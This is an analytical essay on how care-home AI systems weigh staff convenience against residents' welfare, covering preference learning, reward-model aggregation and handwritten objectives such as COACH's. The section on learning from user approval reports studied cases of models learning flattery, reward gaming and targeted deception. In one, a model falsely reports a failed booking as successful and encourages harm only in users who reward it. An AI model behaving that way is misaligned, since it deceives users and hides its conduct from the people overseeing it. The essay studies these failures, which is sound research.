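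In Peter Singer's famous example, a passer-by can save a drowning child with little sacrifice. Scanlon discusses a variation in which someone often walks past a pond where children play unsupervised, and might find the duty to rescue them very burdensome. This person might still have to go in each time, but could reasonably reject a principle that let everyone else do nothing to provide a fence or a lifeguard. An aide who lifts residents by hand every night because the hoist is broken has the same kind of complaint. She may still have to help a resident who needs the toilet tonight, but the provider has to mend the hoist.

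Strain doesn't simply add up, though. A tired back can recover overnight, so 100 light days may do no damage, while ten heavy days in a row may do lasting harm. A developer therefore can't establish that there is an injury by multiplying one minute of effort by 100. The claim of 100 in the table's last row makes sense only if the worker would end up hurt or burnt out.

Saving many workers a little effort helps each of them only a little, but when many workers each run a small risk of serious injury, some are likely to be injured. If 100 workers each run an independent 1% risk of a broken wrist, the chance that at least one breaks a wrist is about 63%. Voorhoeve makes a similar point about colds. Few turn into a life-threatening lung infection, but in a large population some will, and those people have strong claims. A vendor can't dismiss a rare but serious injury just because each worker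 is unlikely to suffer it.

Residents' small losses add up as well. A woman who waits 20 minutes for the toilet once a day will wait more than 240 hours over two years. Aides have days off and sometimes change units, but she is there every day. A system that totals the strain on each worker should also total the waiting for each resident.

Adding over time raises a further difficulty. Suppose 20 residents prefer an aide's arms to the hoist, and she lifts one of them each day for 60 days. Each lift gives the resident comfort worth 4 and costs the aide strain worth 1, which in this example doesn't heal. On any one day, her strain is less than a third of the resident's comfort, so it is irrelevant and she should lift. After 60 days, each resident has had three lifts and gained 12, while the aide has lost 60. Now the residents' claims are each less than a third of hers, so they are irrelevant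 and she should not have lifted anyone. (A plain sum favours the lifts either way, by 240 to 60 overall.)

Joe Horton has argued that cases with several decisions are a serious problem for limited aggregation. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the problem comes from certain principles about how choices at different times should fit together, and gives independent reasons to reject them. Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, accepts that combining groups can reverse which of them wins, but denies that this is devastating.

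Whoever is right, a developer has to choose a period over which to count. Munby thought a single day was typical for lifting. That may be long enough for an aide's muscle fatigue to show, but burnout can take months.

### Should some preferences not count at all?

So far the size of a claim has decided whether it counts, but some preferences are objectionable whatever their size. An aide may, for example, want a resident to suffer for spitting at her. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, argues that social choices should sometimes disregard such preferences.

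There are two ways to stop objectionable preferences from doing damage. A rule can block a bad result after everyone's preferences have been counted, as the American ban on sedating residents for discipline does. Or the people making the choice can decline to count those preferences at all. Goodin favours the second way, partly because counting a wish to degrade someone already shows that person disrespect, even if a rule later blocks the result.

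Goodin looks for reasons to ignore a preference within the person's own other preferences, to avoid simply imposing other people's morals. The aide who wants revenge at eight in the morning may also want to be someone who doesn't take revenge on confused people, so ignoring the first wish respects the second.

Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, explains that discounting malicious preferences wouldn't be enough, because if they count even slightly, those of a large enough group can still outweigh the victim's interests. Chang also discusses the opposite worry, that leaving out some of a person's preferences fails to give that person equal respect.

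The worry would be justified if developers treated every wish for an easier shift as malicious. An aide who wants to sit down for ten minutes has no contempt for anyone. Goodin's argument supports ignoring a wish to punish a resident, but the aide's wish for a rest should count in proportion to its value, which is usually small.

If two ways of washing suit a resident equally well, the aide should use the one that takes her less effort, even if the difference is small.

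Using saved effort to break ties between two residents needs more caution. Kamm describes a choice between saving one person's life and saving another's while also curing a third person's sore throat. In *How to count sore throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé (2025) defend tossing a coin, since letting the sore throat decide would deprive someone of a 50% chance to live. The stakes in a care home are usually lower, but ties can recur every night. If two residents called at once with equally urgent needs, and a scheduler always broke the tie by saving staff effort, the heavier, worse-tempered resident would wait every time.

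### A test for staff claims

When protecting or relieving staff would cost a resident something, these arguments suggest four questions.

1. How serious is the harm to a worker, and how likely is it over the whole period the arrangement would last?
2. Would a measure that is gentler on the resident avert it?
3. Could the provider remove the cause?
4. What would the resident lose over the same period?

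Saving a worker a few minutes of effort can't justify a real loss to a resident. If a gentler measure would prevent the harm to the worker, staff should use it. The harm needs to be weighed against the resident's loss only when it is serious and no gentler measure would prevent it.

If the provider could remove the cause, it should have to do so, but the aide still needs protection tonight. A lower wage bill is the provider's interest and doesn't count as a staff claim at all. (Developers could make some of these answers into constraints.)

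When a woman is terrified of her usual shower and hits the aide who gives it, the case for continuing, from the staff's side, is that it saves three or four minutes. That is too little to justify terrifying her and risking another blow to the aide. If the minutes matter because another resident is waiting in a wet bed, that resident also has a claim, possibly a serious one.

The towel bath with a second aide is probably better for the woman and safer for the first aide, so their interests hardly conflict. But an aide who gave eight of these baths in a shift would spend nearly half an hour longer than she would on showers, and she might spend much of it bending over beds. The provider could remove that problem by dividing the baths among aides and supplying height-adjustable beds.

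The case for the sedative starts with a real harm, since a blow can cause worse than a bruise. But nobody has yet tried the towels or checked whether lifting the resident's arm hurts her. As long as a gentler measure might work, the aide's claim to protection is a reason for her to try it with a colleague beside her, not to drug the resident. Besides its medical risks, the drug would deprive the resident of an alert afternoon.

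### A case the test leaves undecided

Suppose staff have tried towels, pain relief, a familiar aide and a different time of day, and nothing has helped. The woman needs a full wash once a week to keep her skin from breaking down. About one wash in 50, or roughly one a year, ends with an injury that keeps an aide off work. A third aide would only frighten her more. A doctor proposes a small dose of a sedative before each wash, which would prevent the injuries but leave her drowsy for the afternoon.

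The harm to staff is serious and, over a year, more likely than not. Nobody knows of a gentler measure, and the provider can't buy a solution. The decision therefore depends on how much the woman loses. Suppose the injury counts for 60 and each drowsy afternoon for 1. Her afternoons add up to 52 over a year, so the drug is slightly better, leaving aside its medical risks. If each afternoon counts for 2, the total is 104 and the drug is clearly worse.

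Nobody can say with confidence whether the right number is 1 or 2, because it depends on what her afternoons are like when she is awake, and she can't tell anyone. Someone who thinks that harming a resident needs a stronger reason than failing to protect an aide would also want the drug to be more than slightly better. If her skin allowed it, staff could wash her every ten days instead of every week. That would reduce both the injuries without the drug and the drowsy afternoons with it by about 30%, so the choice would be just as close.

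## How can convenience enter an AI through staff feedback without anyone choosing it?

A developer who writes an objective by hand has to decide how much weight to give a resident's drowsy afternoon relative to an aide's injury, but one who trains the system on staff feedback can avoid making that decision. Staff pick the suggestions they prefer, and training finds scores that fit their choices. The data look the same whether an aide picks a suggestion because she is afraid the resident will hit her, because she thinks it is best for the resident, or because it gets her to the next room sooner.

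### How a system learns from comparisons

Suppose a vendor wants to train an advisory AI on what staff think about baths. The AI shows a care worker two suggestions for the same resident, such as a towel bath and a sedative, and the worker picks the one they think is better. The vendor collects thousands of these choices.

The vendor then fits a reward model, which gives every suggestion a score. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a rater picks suggestion A over suggestion B:

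P(A over B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A scores one point more than B. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

Finally, the vendor tunes the AI so that its suggestions earn high scores, usually with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour. The reward model now scores suggestions in place of the staff, including ones that no aide has rated.

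### What the ratings leave out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data. It gives the hypothetical example of a college admissions chatbot that learns from its users, most of whom come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the few who needed the grant.

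In a care home, hidden context would include the rater's job, her shift, whether a resident hit her last week and whether her manager can see her answers. A vendor could easily record the job and the shift. Motive is harder to record, because an aide may not want to admit that she is in a hurry, and she may be both hurried and afraid.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the answers people give as feedback range from stable preferences to responses that reflect no preference at all, and that developers lack tools to tell which they have. An aide who completes ten comparisons on her phone at the end of a double shift could easily give the second kind.

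### Sedation wins by 60 to 40

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on such data ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against each other option, averaged across those options.

Suppose 60% of ratings rank sedation first, the usual shower second and the towel bath last, while the other 40% rank them in reverse.

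| Option | Share won against sedation | Share won against shower | Share won against towel bath | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedation | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Usual shower | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Towel bath | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.8 |

Sedation wins. Borda count isn't to blame here, since sedation also beats each of the other options by a simple majority.

Tuning can then exaggerate the lead. Fitting the formula to these ratings gives scores of about 0.27 for sedation, 0 for the shower and −0.27 for the towel bath. If the AI originally suggested each option a third of the time, light tuning would raise sedation to 43% of suggestions. Tuning ten times as strong would raise it to 93% and leave the towel bath with less than 1%, although 40% of the ratings put it first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that strong tuning can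 turn a small gap in scores into a large change in behaviour.

The theorem assumes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons, every pair of options compared equally often, and a model free to give each option any score. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) restates the result for unlimited data and examines pairs on which every kind of rater agrees. In the ideal case, training preserves that agreement. If frightened aides and hurried aides both prefer a towel bath to a struggle in the shower, the system will learn to score the towel bath higher.

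Real reward models score every suggestion with one shared set of parameters, which weakens even this guarantee. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a restricted model can reverse a preference that all raters share.

They also explain why near-copies of an option can change a Borda result. Suppose that in another home the only options are a towel bath and a sedative, and the towel bath wins because 60% of raters prefer it. The AI then generates a second version of the sedative suggestion with clumsier wording, which everyone ranks just below the first. The original sedative suggestion now scores 1.4, because it wins 0.4 against the towel bath and 1.0 against its own copy. The towel bath scores only 1.2, from 0.6 against each version, so the sedative wins even though no rater has changed their mind about it. Language models produce many versions of the same advice, so this could happen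 by accident, though researchers have proposed giving less weight to options with many near-copies.

### When raters try to steer the result

Staff who understand how the system learns may stop answering honestly, sometimes for good reasons. In the 60–40 example, the aides who favour the towel bath could pretend to like the usual shower best. The shower would then score 1.4 and beat sedation, which would stay at 1.2. The aides would have protected residents from the drug, but every rater would now appear to prefer the shower to the towel bath.

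*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. However, any method that gives raters no reason to lie can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit, where k is the number of raters. The paper's own method leaves raters little to gain by lying, but it needs extra assumptions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a related problem. When ratings are noisy, the trained model depends on how strongly people report their preferences, so raters can gain by exaggerating.

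Few aides will know any of this or have time to act on it, but a manager who wants the system to favour shorter baths might have both the knowledge and the time.

### Why more ratings don't separate safety from convenience

Two homes could both produce the 60–40 split for different reasons. In the first, the 60% prefer sedation because they have seen colleagues injured and are afraid. In the second, they want to finish sooner. Suppose sedation rather than a towel bath is worth 60 to each frightened aide but only 1 to each hurried one, and the other 40% prefer the towel bath by 10 in both homes. The average value of sedation to the raters is then 32 in the first home and −3.4 in the second. If the vendor could see these numbers, it would give the two homes opposite advice, even before considering what sedation does to the resident. But the ratings are identical, so the vendor could not tell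 the homes apart by collecting more ratings.

More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed way of learning from such comparisons can always recover how options rank by their average value to the raters. People who care a great deal may choose more consistently, which would leave some trace of how strongly they feel in the data. But Halpern and colleagues show that the overall percentages can match even when the average values differ. They note that response times can reveal how strongly people feel, but in a care home a quick answer might only mean that the rater had to respond to a call bell.

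Even the 60% is ambiguous. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, analyse what can produce a split in anonymous either/or ratings. By their formula, 60% for sedation over the towel bath could mean that only 20% of answers express a real preference for sedation, while the other 80% come from people with no preference who had to choose and split evenly. It could also mean that some staff firmly prefer sedation and others firmly prefer the bath, or that every aide wavers but leans slightly towards sedation.

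Saravanan and colleagues show that letting raters answer "no preference" and asking the same person the same question again would distinguish these cases. If aides fall into two firm camps, different aides would disagree 48% of the time, but none would contradict herself. If every aide wavers, each would disagree with herself as often as with her colleagues. The team tested this only on artificial data.

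Neither change reveals a motive. An aide who always picks the sedative because a resident once broke her wrist will give the same answers as one who always picks it because she wants to leave on time. To tell them apart, the vendor has to ask a different question, such as which option is safer for the aide or which will frighten the resident less. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, recommend stating this kind of context. They report that raters agree on ordinary comparisons only about 65% of the time, and they built more than 20,000 paired examples in which changing the context reverses the right answer. Existing reward models made some use of the context but often gave it too little weight, and training on the examples helped.

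Other methods look for hidden groups in the ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The model's inputs explained 53% of the variation in scores on chatbot data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, compared with 89% and 77% on the two sets separately. The lower figure for the mixed data revealed that raters were applying different standards. But if all the aides in a home are equally hurried, they won't disagree, and the method won't detect the hurry's effect on their ratings.

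The resident hasn't rated anything. If ten aides split six to four, adding three residents who ranked the towel bath first and sedation last would reverse the result. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to learn a separate reward function for each group of raters, without labels saying who belongs to which, so that a minority's preferences aren't lost in an average. But the method can find only groups that gave ratings, so it would miss a resident who can't compare two suggestions on a screen.

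### Quiet logs and calm residents

Training an AI on incident counts instead of staff ratings can also reward sedation, even though the counts look more objective. Suppose a resident is awake 14 hours a day and hits someone once every 70 waking hours, or about six times a month. A drug that makes her sleep for six of those 14 hours would cut the count to between three and four a month. This would be recorded as a 43% improvement even if her care was just as frightening as before while she was awake.

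The label "calm" has the same weakness, because a calm person may be content, sedated or too frightened to resist. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025) describes a simulated assistant for people with dementia whose reward has separate terms for anger, confusion, forgetfulness and disengagement. The disengagement term gives developers at least a chance to tell a peaceful resident from a withdrawn one.

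Sensors don't remove staff judgment from the data. In *Environmental Triggers of Specific Subtypes of Agitation in People With Dementia*, 37 hospital patients wore sensors for a week each while an app prompted ward nurses to record agitation. A model trained on such data learns which pulse and movement patterns go with what nurses call agitation. If nurses notice shouting more often than silent distress, the model will also detect shouting more often. Bono, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal sensing and machine learning for continuous monitoring of agitation in dementia*, describe the usual questionnaires as subjective and prone to bias, and say poor measurement contributes to the overuse of psychotropic drugs. Their own system still relies on staff ratings, though ratings made on the spot should suffer less from faulty memory than ones made weeks later.

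Dismissed alerts can mislead a system in another way. Staff in the English homes with constant alarms ignored many of them, often correctly. A monitor that treats every ignored alert as false will also learn from those that staff were too busy to answer, and it may stop sending alerts for residents who rarely complain. Staff can't respond to alerts that are no longer sent, so the monitor will get no new data to correct the mistake.

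Care staff have a stake in the records they write. An aide who pulled a resident's sore arm through a sleeve may write "resistive during dressing" and not mention pulling the arm. From a hundred such notes, a system would learn that the resident is difficult but not that her arm hurts. Records can also be inaccurate in ways that disadvantage staff, because aides don't report every time a resident hits them.

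None of this requires dishonesty. Each aide may write an accurate note about the part of the event that she had to deal with.

### What happened when models learned from users' approval

No published experiment appears to have trained a care AI on care home staff's ratings and then measured what happened to residents. The closest evidence comes from chatbots that learned to please their users.

Meta ran the largest such test with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether users of the company's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They tuned versions of the chatbot with different weights on that prediction, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed, and tried each version on at least a million prompts. A weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness scores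 by 4%, while a weight of 0.3 raised the rate of hearts by 28% and lowered helpfulness scores by 16%.

The chatbot also learned to end conversations. Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly tuned version, and both tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

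The reward model predicted approval well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. But approval was the wrong thing to maximise. An advisory AI tuned to please aides in the middle of a shift might similarly learn to give a quick answer without asking whether it hurts the resident to lift her arm.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept such behaviour in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried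 it liked it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

Simulations have produced worse behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on approval from simulated users. The model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed out of the user's sight. In conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who would reward this, even when they made up only 2% of users. It behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no deterioration.

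An advisory AI that knows which unit is asking could develop a similar pattern. When a well-staffed day shift asks, it might suggest towel baths. When a night shift that rewards such advice asks, it might suggest calling the doctor. A tester who asked only the day shift would find nothing wrong.

The effect isn't inevitable. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models, all small by current standards, in three of these simulated settings. Half of the users in each setting rewarded harmful or flattering answers. When the model acted as a life coach, larger models exploited these users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), partly because they found harmless ways to earn high ratings. When the model acted as a general chatbot advising people on whether to try something harmful, larger models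 exploited these users more (0.81). Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would behave harmfully, so a vendor can't assume that a bigger model or a good safety score will protect residents.

These users were rating advice about their own lives, whereas aides would be rating advice about someone else's care, and much of the harm from bad advice would fall on a resident who gives no feedback. In that respect the care home is a harder case. But aides have training and professional duties, many care about the residents, and a sedative still needs a prescription.

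In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to talk as a caregiver with simulated dementia patients. The model earned rewards when the patient's distress or resistance fell, and further rewards from an AI judge for completing the care task, treating the patient well and leaving them in a good state. The experiment did not use staff ratings as the reward. In 200 test scenarios, the model's average score for quality of care was 0.82, against 0.74 for the best rival training method. Serious safety violations fell from 7.6% to 2.1% of conversations.

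Much of that safety came from a veto that cancelled the reward for any conversation with a serious violation. Without the veto, the rate was 6.8%, so rewarding lower distress and resistance had done little by itself to prevent violations. The veto covers coercion only when the patient becomes more upset, so a caregiver who pressures a patient into silence might avoid it. The judge's score for person-centred treatment could still count against that caregiver.

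### Why staff should still give feedback

If the developer stopped learning from staff to keep their convenience out of the system, it would lose much of what the system could know about residents who can't speak for themselves. The aide who washes a woman every morning may know that she hums before she lashes out, or that she hates having wet hair. Relatives and doctors seldom see her being washed. Without the aide's account, the developer would have to rely on minutes, movements and incident counts, which also leave out the resident's experience.

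Staff also catch problems that engineers miss. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes a robot that several dementia care sites used for conversation and mental exercise. Caregivers' comments led the developers to change the session length, the choice of prompts and what the robot does when a conversation breaks down. Workers can teach by demonstration as well as by rating. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), nurses, therapists and family carers taught a pair of robot arms tasks over three visits to a test home. On the last visit, they chose the tasks themselves.

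Ratings are also one of the few ways a developer can learn that a worker is in danger. If the developer discarded every rating that might reflect self-interest, it would lose the warning from an aide who has stopped reporting punches because nobody acts on the reports.

The timing of staff ratings also matters. Aides who are new to towel baths find them awkward and slow, but they get quicker with practice. A vendor that collected its comparisons in the first week might find that raters prefer sedation 60–40. If practice later led a fifth of all raters to switch, the towel bath would win 60–40. But a system that had already learned to suggest sedation would give those aides few chances to practise.

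## How can staff and resident claims be written into the objective?

A developer who doesn't want staff ratings to settle the trade-off between staff and residents can write the objective by hand. Researchers in Toronto did this for COACH, a system that helps people with dementia wash their hands. A camera above the sink follows the hands while software estimates which step the person has reached. COACH can then wait, play a prompt such as a reminder to use the soap, or call a caregiver.

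*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, by Boger, Poupart and colleagues, lists the points used in the 2005 version of COACH. The system earned 300 points for a finished wash and 3 for each step reached for the first time. It lost 4, 5 or 7 points for a prompt, with 7 for the most detailed. It lost 1,000 points for calling a caregiver, more than three times what it earned for a finished wash, so it never called anyone.

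The researchers chose 1,000 only for an experiment. Thirty professional caregivers rated videos in which either an experienced caregiver or the software had chosen the prompts. The raters didn't know that software was involved, and a call for help might have revealed it. In ordinary use, the researchers wanted COACH to call someone when the person was unlikely to finish or would need too much prompting.

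The penalty for calling a caregiver determines how unlikely the person must be to finish alone before COACH should call. The 2005 model assumed that a call always gets the person's hands washed. Under that assumption, and leaving out the points for steps and prompts, a call with a penalty of 60 earns 300 − 60 = 240 points. Carrying on without help earns an average of 300 × p, where p is the chance that the person finishes alone. COACH should therefore call when p is below 80%. With a penalty of 150, it should call when p is below 50%, and with a penalty of 300 or more, it should never call. The penalty therefore affects both how long a confused person waits at the sink for help and how often a caregiver is interrupted.

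### Whose cost is a call for help?

Boger and colleagues wanted to relieve caregivers of stress and constant monitoring, and to help people with dementia do more for themselves with less frustration. A call for help interrupts the caregiver and may make the person feel less independent, but a single penalty for the call doesn't show how much is for each effect. If a home hired another aide, the part for interrupted work should fall and the rest should stay the same.

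*Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes a later version in which the costs depend more on the person at the sink. Detailed prompts cost more because they can make someone feel less independent, and all prompts cost more if the person is aware of what they are doing. Calling a caregiver has a high cost if the person is aware or responsive. The researchers give no reason for the cost of calls, but this pattern fits a concern for the person's independence better than a concern for the caregiver's time, since a call interrupts the caregiver just as much whether or not the person is aware or responsive.

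In simulations, the later version's own policy scored 4.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for never doing anything and −105 for calling a caregiver at every opportunity. Even for the simulated people who were least aware and least responsive, constant calls scored far worse than no help (−75.2 against −2.0), though a daughter whose mother was stuck at the sink might disagree with that ranking.

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of this version with six residents of a long-term care facility. The five with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.9 of the five steps on their own with COACH and 4.4 without it. With COACH, they needed an average of 0.6 interactions with the caregiver per wash, compared with 1.7 without it. The sixth resident, who had severe dementia, needed about 15 interactions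 per wash with or without COACH.

Both residents and staff seem to have benefited, but the trial was very small, and the caregiver still had to watch from the hallway. The trial also can't show whether COACH makes staff safer, because the researchers excluded people with a history of violence and withdrew one woman, for her own sake and the caregiver's, when her aggression worried them.

About half of COACH's prompts were mistaken, and one resident told it to shut up, so it makes sense for the objective to subtract points for each prompt. Another resident regularly skipped the soap. When COACH prompted her to use it, she often answered, "No thank you, I don't want to." COACH couldn't process speech, and its objective had no term for a refusal. In one session, it prompted her twice to use the soap and then called the caregiver, who pointed to the soap and got her to use it. Clean hands matter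 in a care home, but an objective that rewards only a finished wash counts her refusal only as a delay.

Boger and colleagues knew their points were rough. They noted that developers can learn from data how people respond to prompts, but not how much each outcome is worth. Caregivers struggle to assign a number to a half-finished wash, although they often "recognize a good policy when they see it". The researchers therefore planned to have caregivers criticise COACH's behaviour, then adjust the points until the best policy matched the criticism.

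Letting caregivers say what was wrong with a suggestion would reveal more than asking them to pick one of two. But if they mostly objected to being interrupted, the adjustment would increase the penalty for calling them, and residents would wait longer because of a change that looked technical. In 2009, Hoey and colleagues were still setting the points by hand, but by then they wanted to draw on the views of users as well as caregivers.

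### Do newer systems count staff?

Two robots for people with dementia, both from 2025 and tested only in simulation, have no staff term in their rewards. The robot in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* helps someone through a task such as shopping. It earns 50 points for each completed part of the task. It loses 5 points for each step in which the person is angry and 1 for each step in which they are forgetful, confused or disengaged. It also loses up to 5 points for giving help, which encourages it to help no more than necessary.

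*Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that prompts people to talk about their memories. The robot earns points for relevant answers, a good mood and a lack of confusion, and loses 200 points if the session stops early. It loses 7.5 points for a round in which the person is upset, confused and silent, so the penalty for an early stop equals that for nearly 27 such rounds. This is sensible if sessions stop because the robot has upset someone, but less so if the person stops for an unrelated reason, such as wanting lunch.

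Leaving staff out of the objective may be reasonable for a robot that only talks, since no care worker has to lift or wash anyone on its advice. Song and colleagues trained a simulated caregiver whose task is closer to an aide's, and part of its reward depends on how much the patient resists. On their resistance scale, pushing the caregiver away scores 3 and shaking one's head scores 2. A falling score could mean that a worker is safer, or only that a resident has stopped saying no. The veto on serious violations covers only harm to the patient.

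*Using Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Responses in Care Processes* (Verhoef and Lu, 2023) combines harm to staff and harm to residents in a single score. It uses reports of 21,384 aggressive incidents involving 1,115 people with intellectual disabilities in Dutch residential care. A staff response loses 4 points if it leads to aggression against people and 3 if it leads to self-injury. It loses another 2 if staff hold the person by force or seclude them, while talking or doing nothing carries no penalty. A response gains 1 point if no further incident follows within nine days.

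These points imply an exchange rate between seclusion and assaults. A quiet nine days scores 5 points more than another assault, so seclusion, which loses 2 points, raises the total score if it turns more than 40% of would-be assaults into quiet spells (ignoring anything that happens later). The penalty for an assault is the same for a slap as for a broken jaw. It doesn't reflect only staff interests, because the victim may be a relative or another resident.

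The system learned to recommend talking or doing nothing, the two responses that lose no points, and Verhoef and Lu acknowledge the connection. For self-injury, it recommended doing nothing. The points depend on what kind of incident comes next, not on how badly the person is hurting themselves now. Overall, the learned policies scored about the same as what staff already did most often.

A staff term can also be too small to matter. *NurseSchedRL* (2025), a system that assigns nurses to patients, subtracts points when a nurse is tired:

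reward = 2 + 5 × skill match − 0.0005 × distance − 0.2 × fatigue + continuity bonus

Fatigue here runs from 0 to 1, so the penalty for even a completely exhausted nurse is only 0.2 points. A difference of more than 0.04 in skill match outweighs that. A vendor could truthfully say that such a system takes account of staff wellbeing, although it would hardly ever let a tired nurse rest.

### A weighted sum for the bath

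These systems mostly use a weighted sum, which multiplies each consideration by a weight and adds up the results. The table applies one to the woman who hits the aide showering her. All the figures are invented, and lower totals are better. Each percentage point of injury risk adds 1 point, and each minute spent by each staff member involved adds w points.

| | Usual shower | Towel bath with a second aide | Sedation, then shower |
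|---|---|---|---|
| Resident's distress | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Harm from the drug | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Risk of injury to an aide | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Staff minutes | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Total cost | 11 + 20w | 3 + 35w | 8 + 15w |

If staff time has no weight (w = 0), the towel bath has the lowest total by a wide margin, at 3. As w rises, its 35 minutes of staff time add more to its total. At w = 0.25, the towel bath and sedation both total 11.75, and above that sedation has the lowest total.

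We can judge whether 0.25 is reasonable by comparing extra work with an injury. An injury that is certain to happen carries a penalty of 100 points, and at w = 0.25 so do 400 minutes of work. A developer who sets w any higher is therefore treating an injury to an aide as less bad than six hours and 40 minutes of extra work, and few aides would agree. If an injury is as bad as 100 hours of work, w is about 0.017, and the towel bath beats sedation by about 3.6 to 8.3.

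Now suppose the developer leaves out the harm from the drug. Sedation's total falls to 2 + 15w, which is lower than the towel bath's at every w, including zero. The developer could easily make this omission by accident, because the system's data may cover only the bath, while the woman is drowsy in the afternoon and may get pneumonia weeks later. Removing staff convenience from an objective doesn't protect a resident if the objective also omits harms to her.

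The result also depends on the developer's estimate of the drug's harm, H. Sedation scores higher once w exceeds (H − 1)/20, so reducing H from 6 to 3 lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.10.

"Staff minutes" combines several different effects. Twenty extra minutes may be ordinary effort, but they may also strain an aide's back, keep another resident waiting or cost the provider wages. Under the test for staff claims, ordinary effort can't justify a real loss to a resident, so it should only break ties. Strain should be counted as a risk of injury, and waiting as a harm to residents.

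A developer could count strain separately by charging for heavy work only when an aide has done a lot of it:

strain cost = k × max(0, minutes of heavy work this shift − 120)

k is the penalty for each minute over the limit, and the 120-minute limit is also invented. An aide who has done an hour of bathing could give the towel bath without a penalty, but for an aide who has already done two hours, every minute would add to the penalty, which would favor sending someone else.

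Even in a careful weighted sum, a large enough gain on one count can make up for any loss on another. The remaining methods try to avoid this weakness in different ways.

### Strict priority

Developers can instead rank the interests and use a lower one only to break ties in those above it. If the resident's welfare comes first, the system chooses the towel bath, which lowers her welfare by 2 points, compared with 6 for the shower and 7 for sedation. If staff safety comes first, the towel bath and sedation tie at 1%, and the system chooses the towel bath because it is better for her. It chooses sedation only if staff minutes come first.

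If the objective puts residents strictly first, staff interests only matter when options are exactly tied for residents, which is rare. Suppose using a hoist would lower a resident's score by 3.0 points and lifting her by hand would lower it by 2.9. The system would tell the aides to lift her by hand, however likely they were to get hurt.

Treating close scores as ties can make the system's preferences circular. For example, if harms within 1 point of each other count as a tie and the quicker option wins ties, the system may prefer option B to A, C to B, and A to C.

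| Way of washing | Harm to resident | Staff minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 30 |
| B | 2.8 | 20 |
| C | 3.6 | 10 |

Method B ranks above A because it is quicker and their harms count as tied, and C ranks above B for the same reason. But A ranks above C, because their harms differ by 1.6, which is too much to count as a tie. A home that compared only its current method with the next quickest could move from A to B to C without noticing a real loss to the resident.

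### Separate scores for each party

Another approach is to keep a separate score for each party and discard an option only if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The remaining options are called Pareto-optimal. In the bath example, all three options remain because sedation is the quickest, the towel bath is the best for the resident, and the shower is slightly better for the resident than sedation and quicker than the towel bath.

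Separate scores let an aide or a relative see who gains and who loses before anyone combines the scores. But they don't produce a decision, and an aide may not want to study nine scores at eight in the morning. They also offer little protection against putting staff convenience first. The option that takes staff the least time is never ruled out, however badly it treats the resident, because no other option scores better on staff time.

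They can reveal a choice that a weighted sum would miss. No set of weights ranks the shower first, even though neither the towel bath nor sedation beats it on every score. This is because one towel bath for every four sedations would, on average, be as good for the resident as the shower, and safer and quicker for staff. Whenever a mixture does better than a compromise in this way, a weighted sum scores at least one of the mixed options above the compromise.

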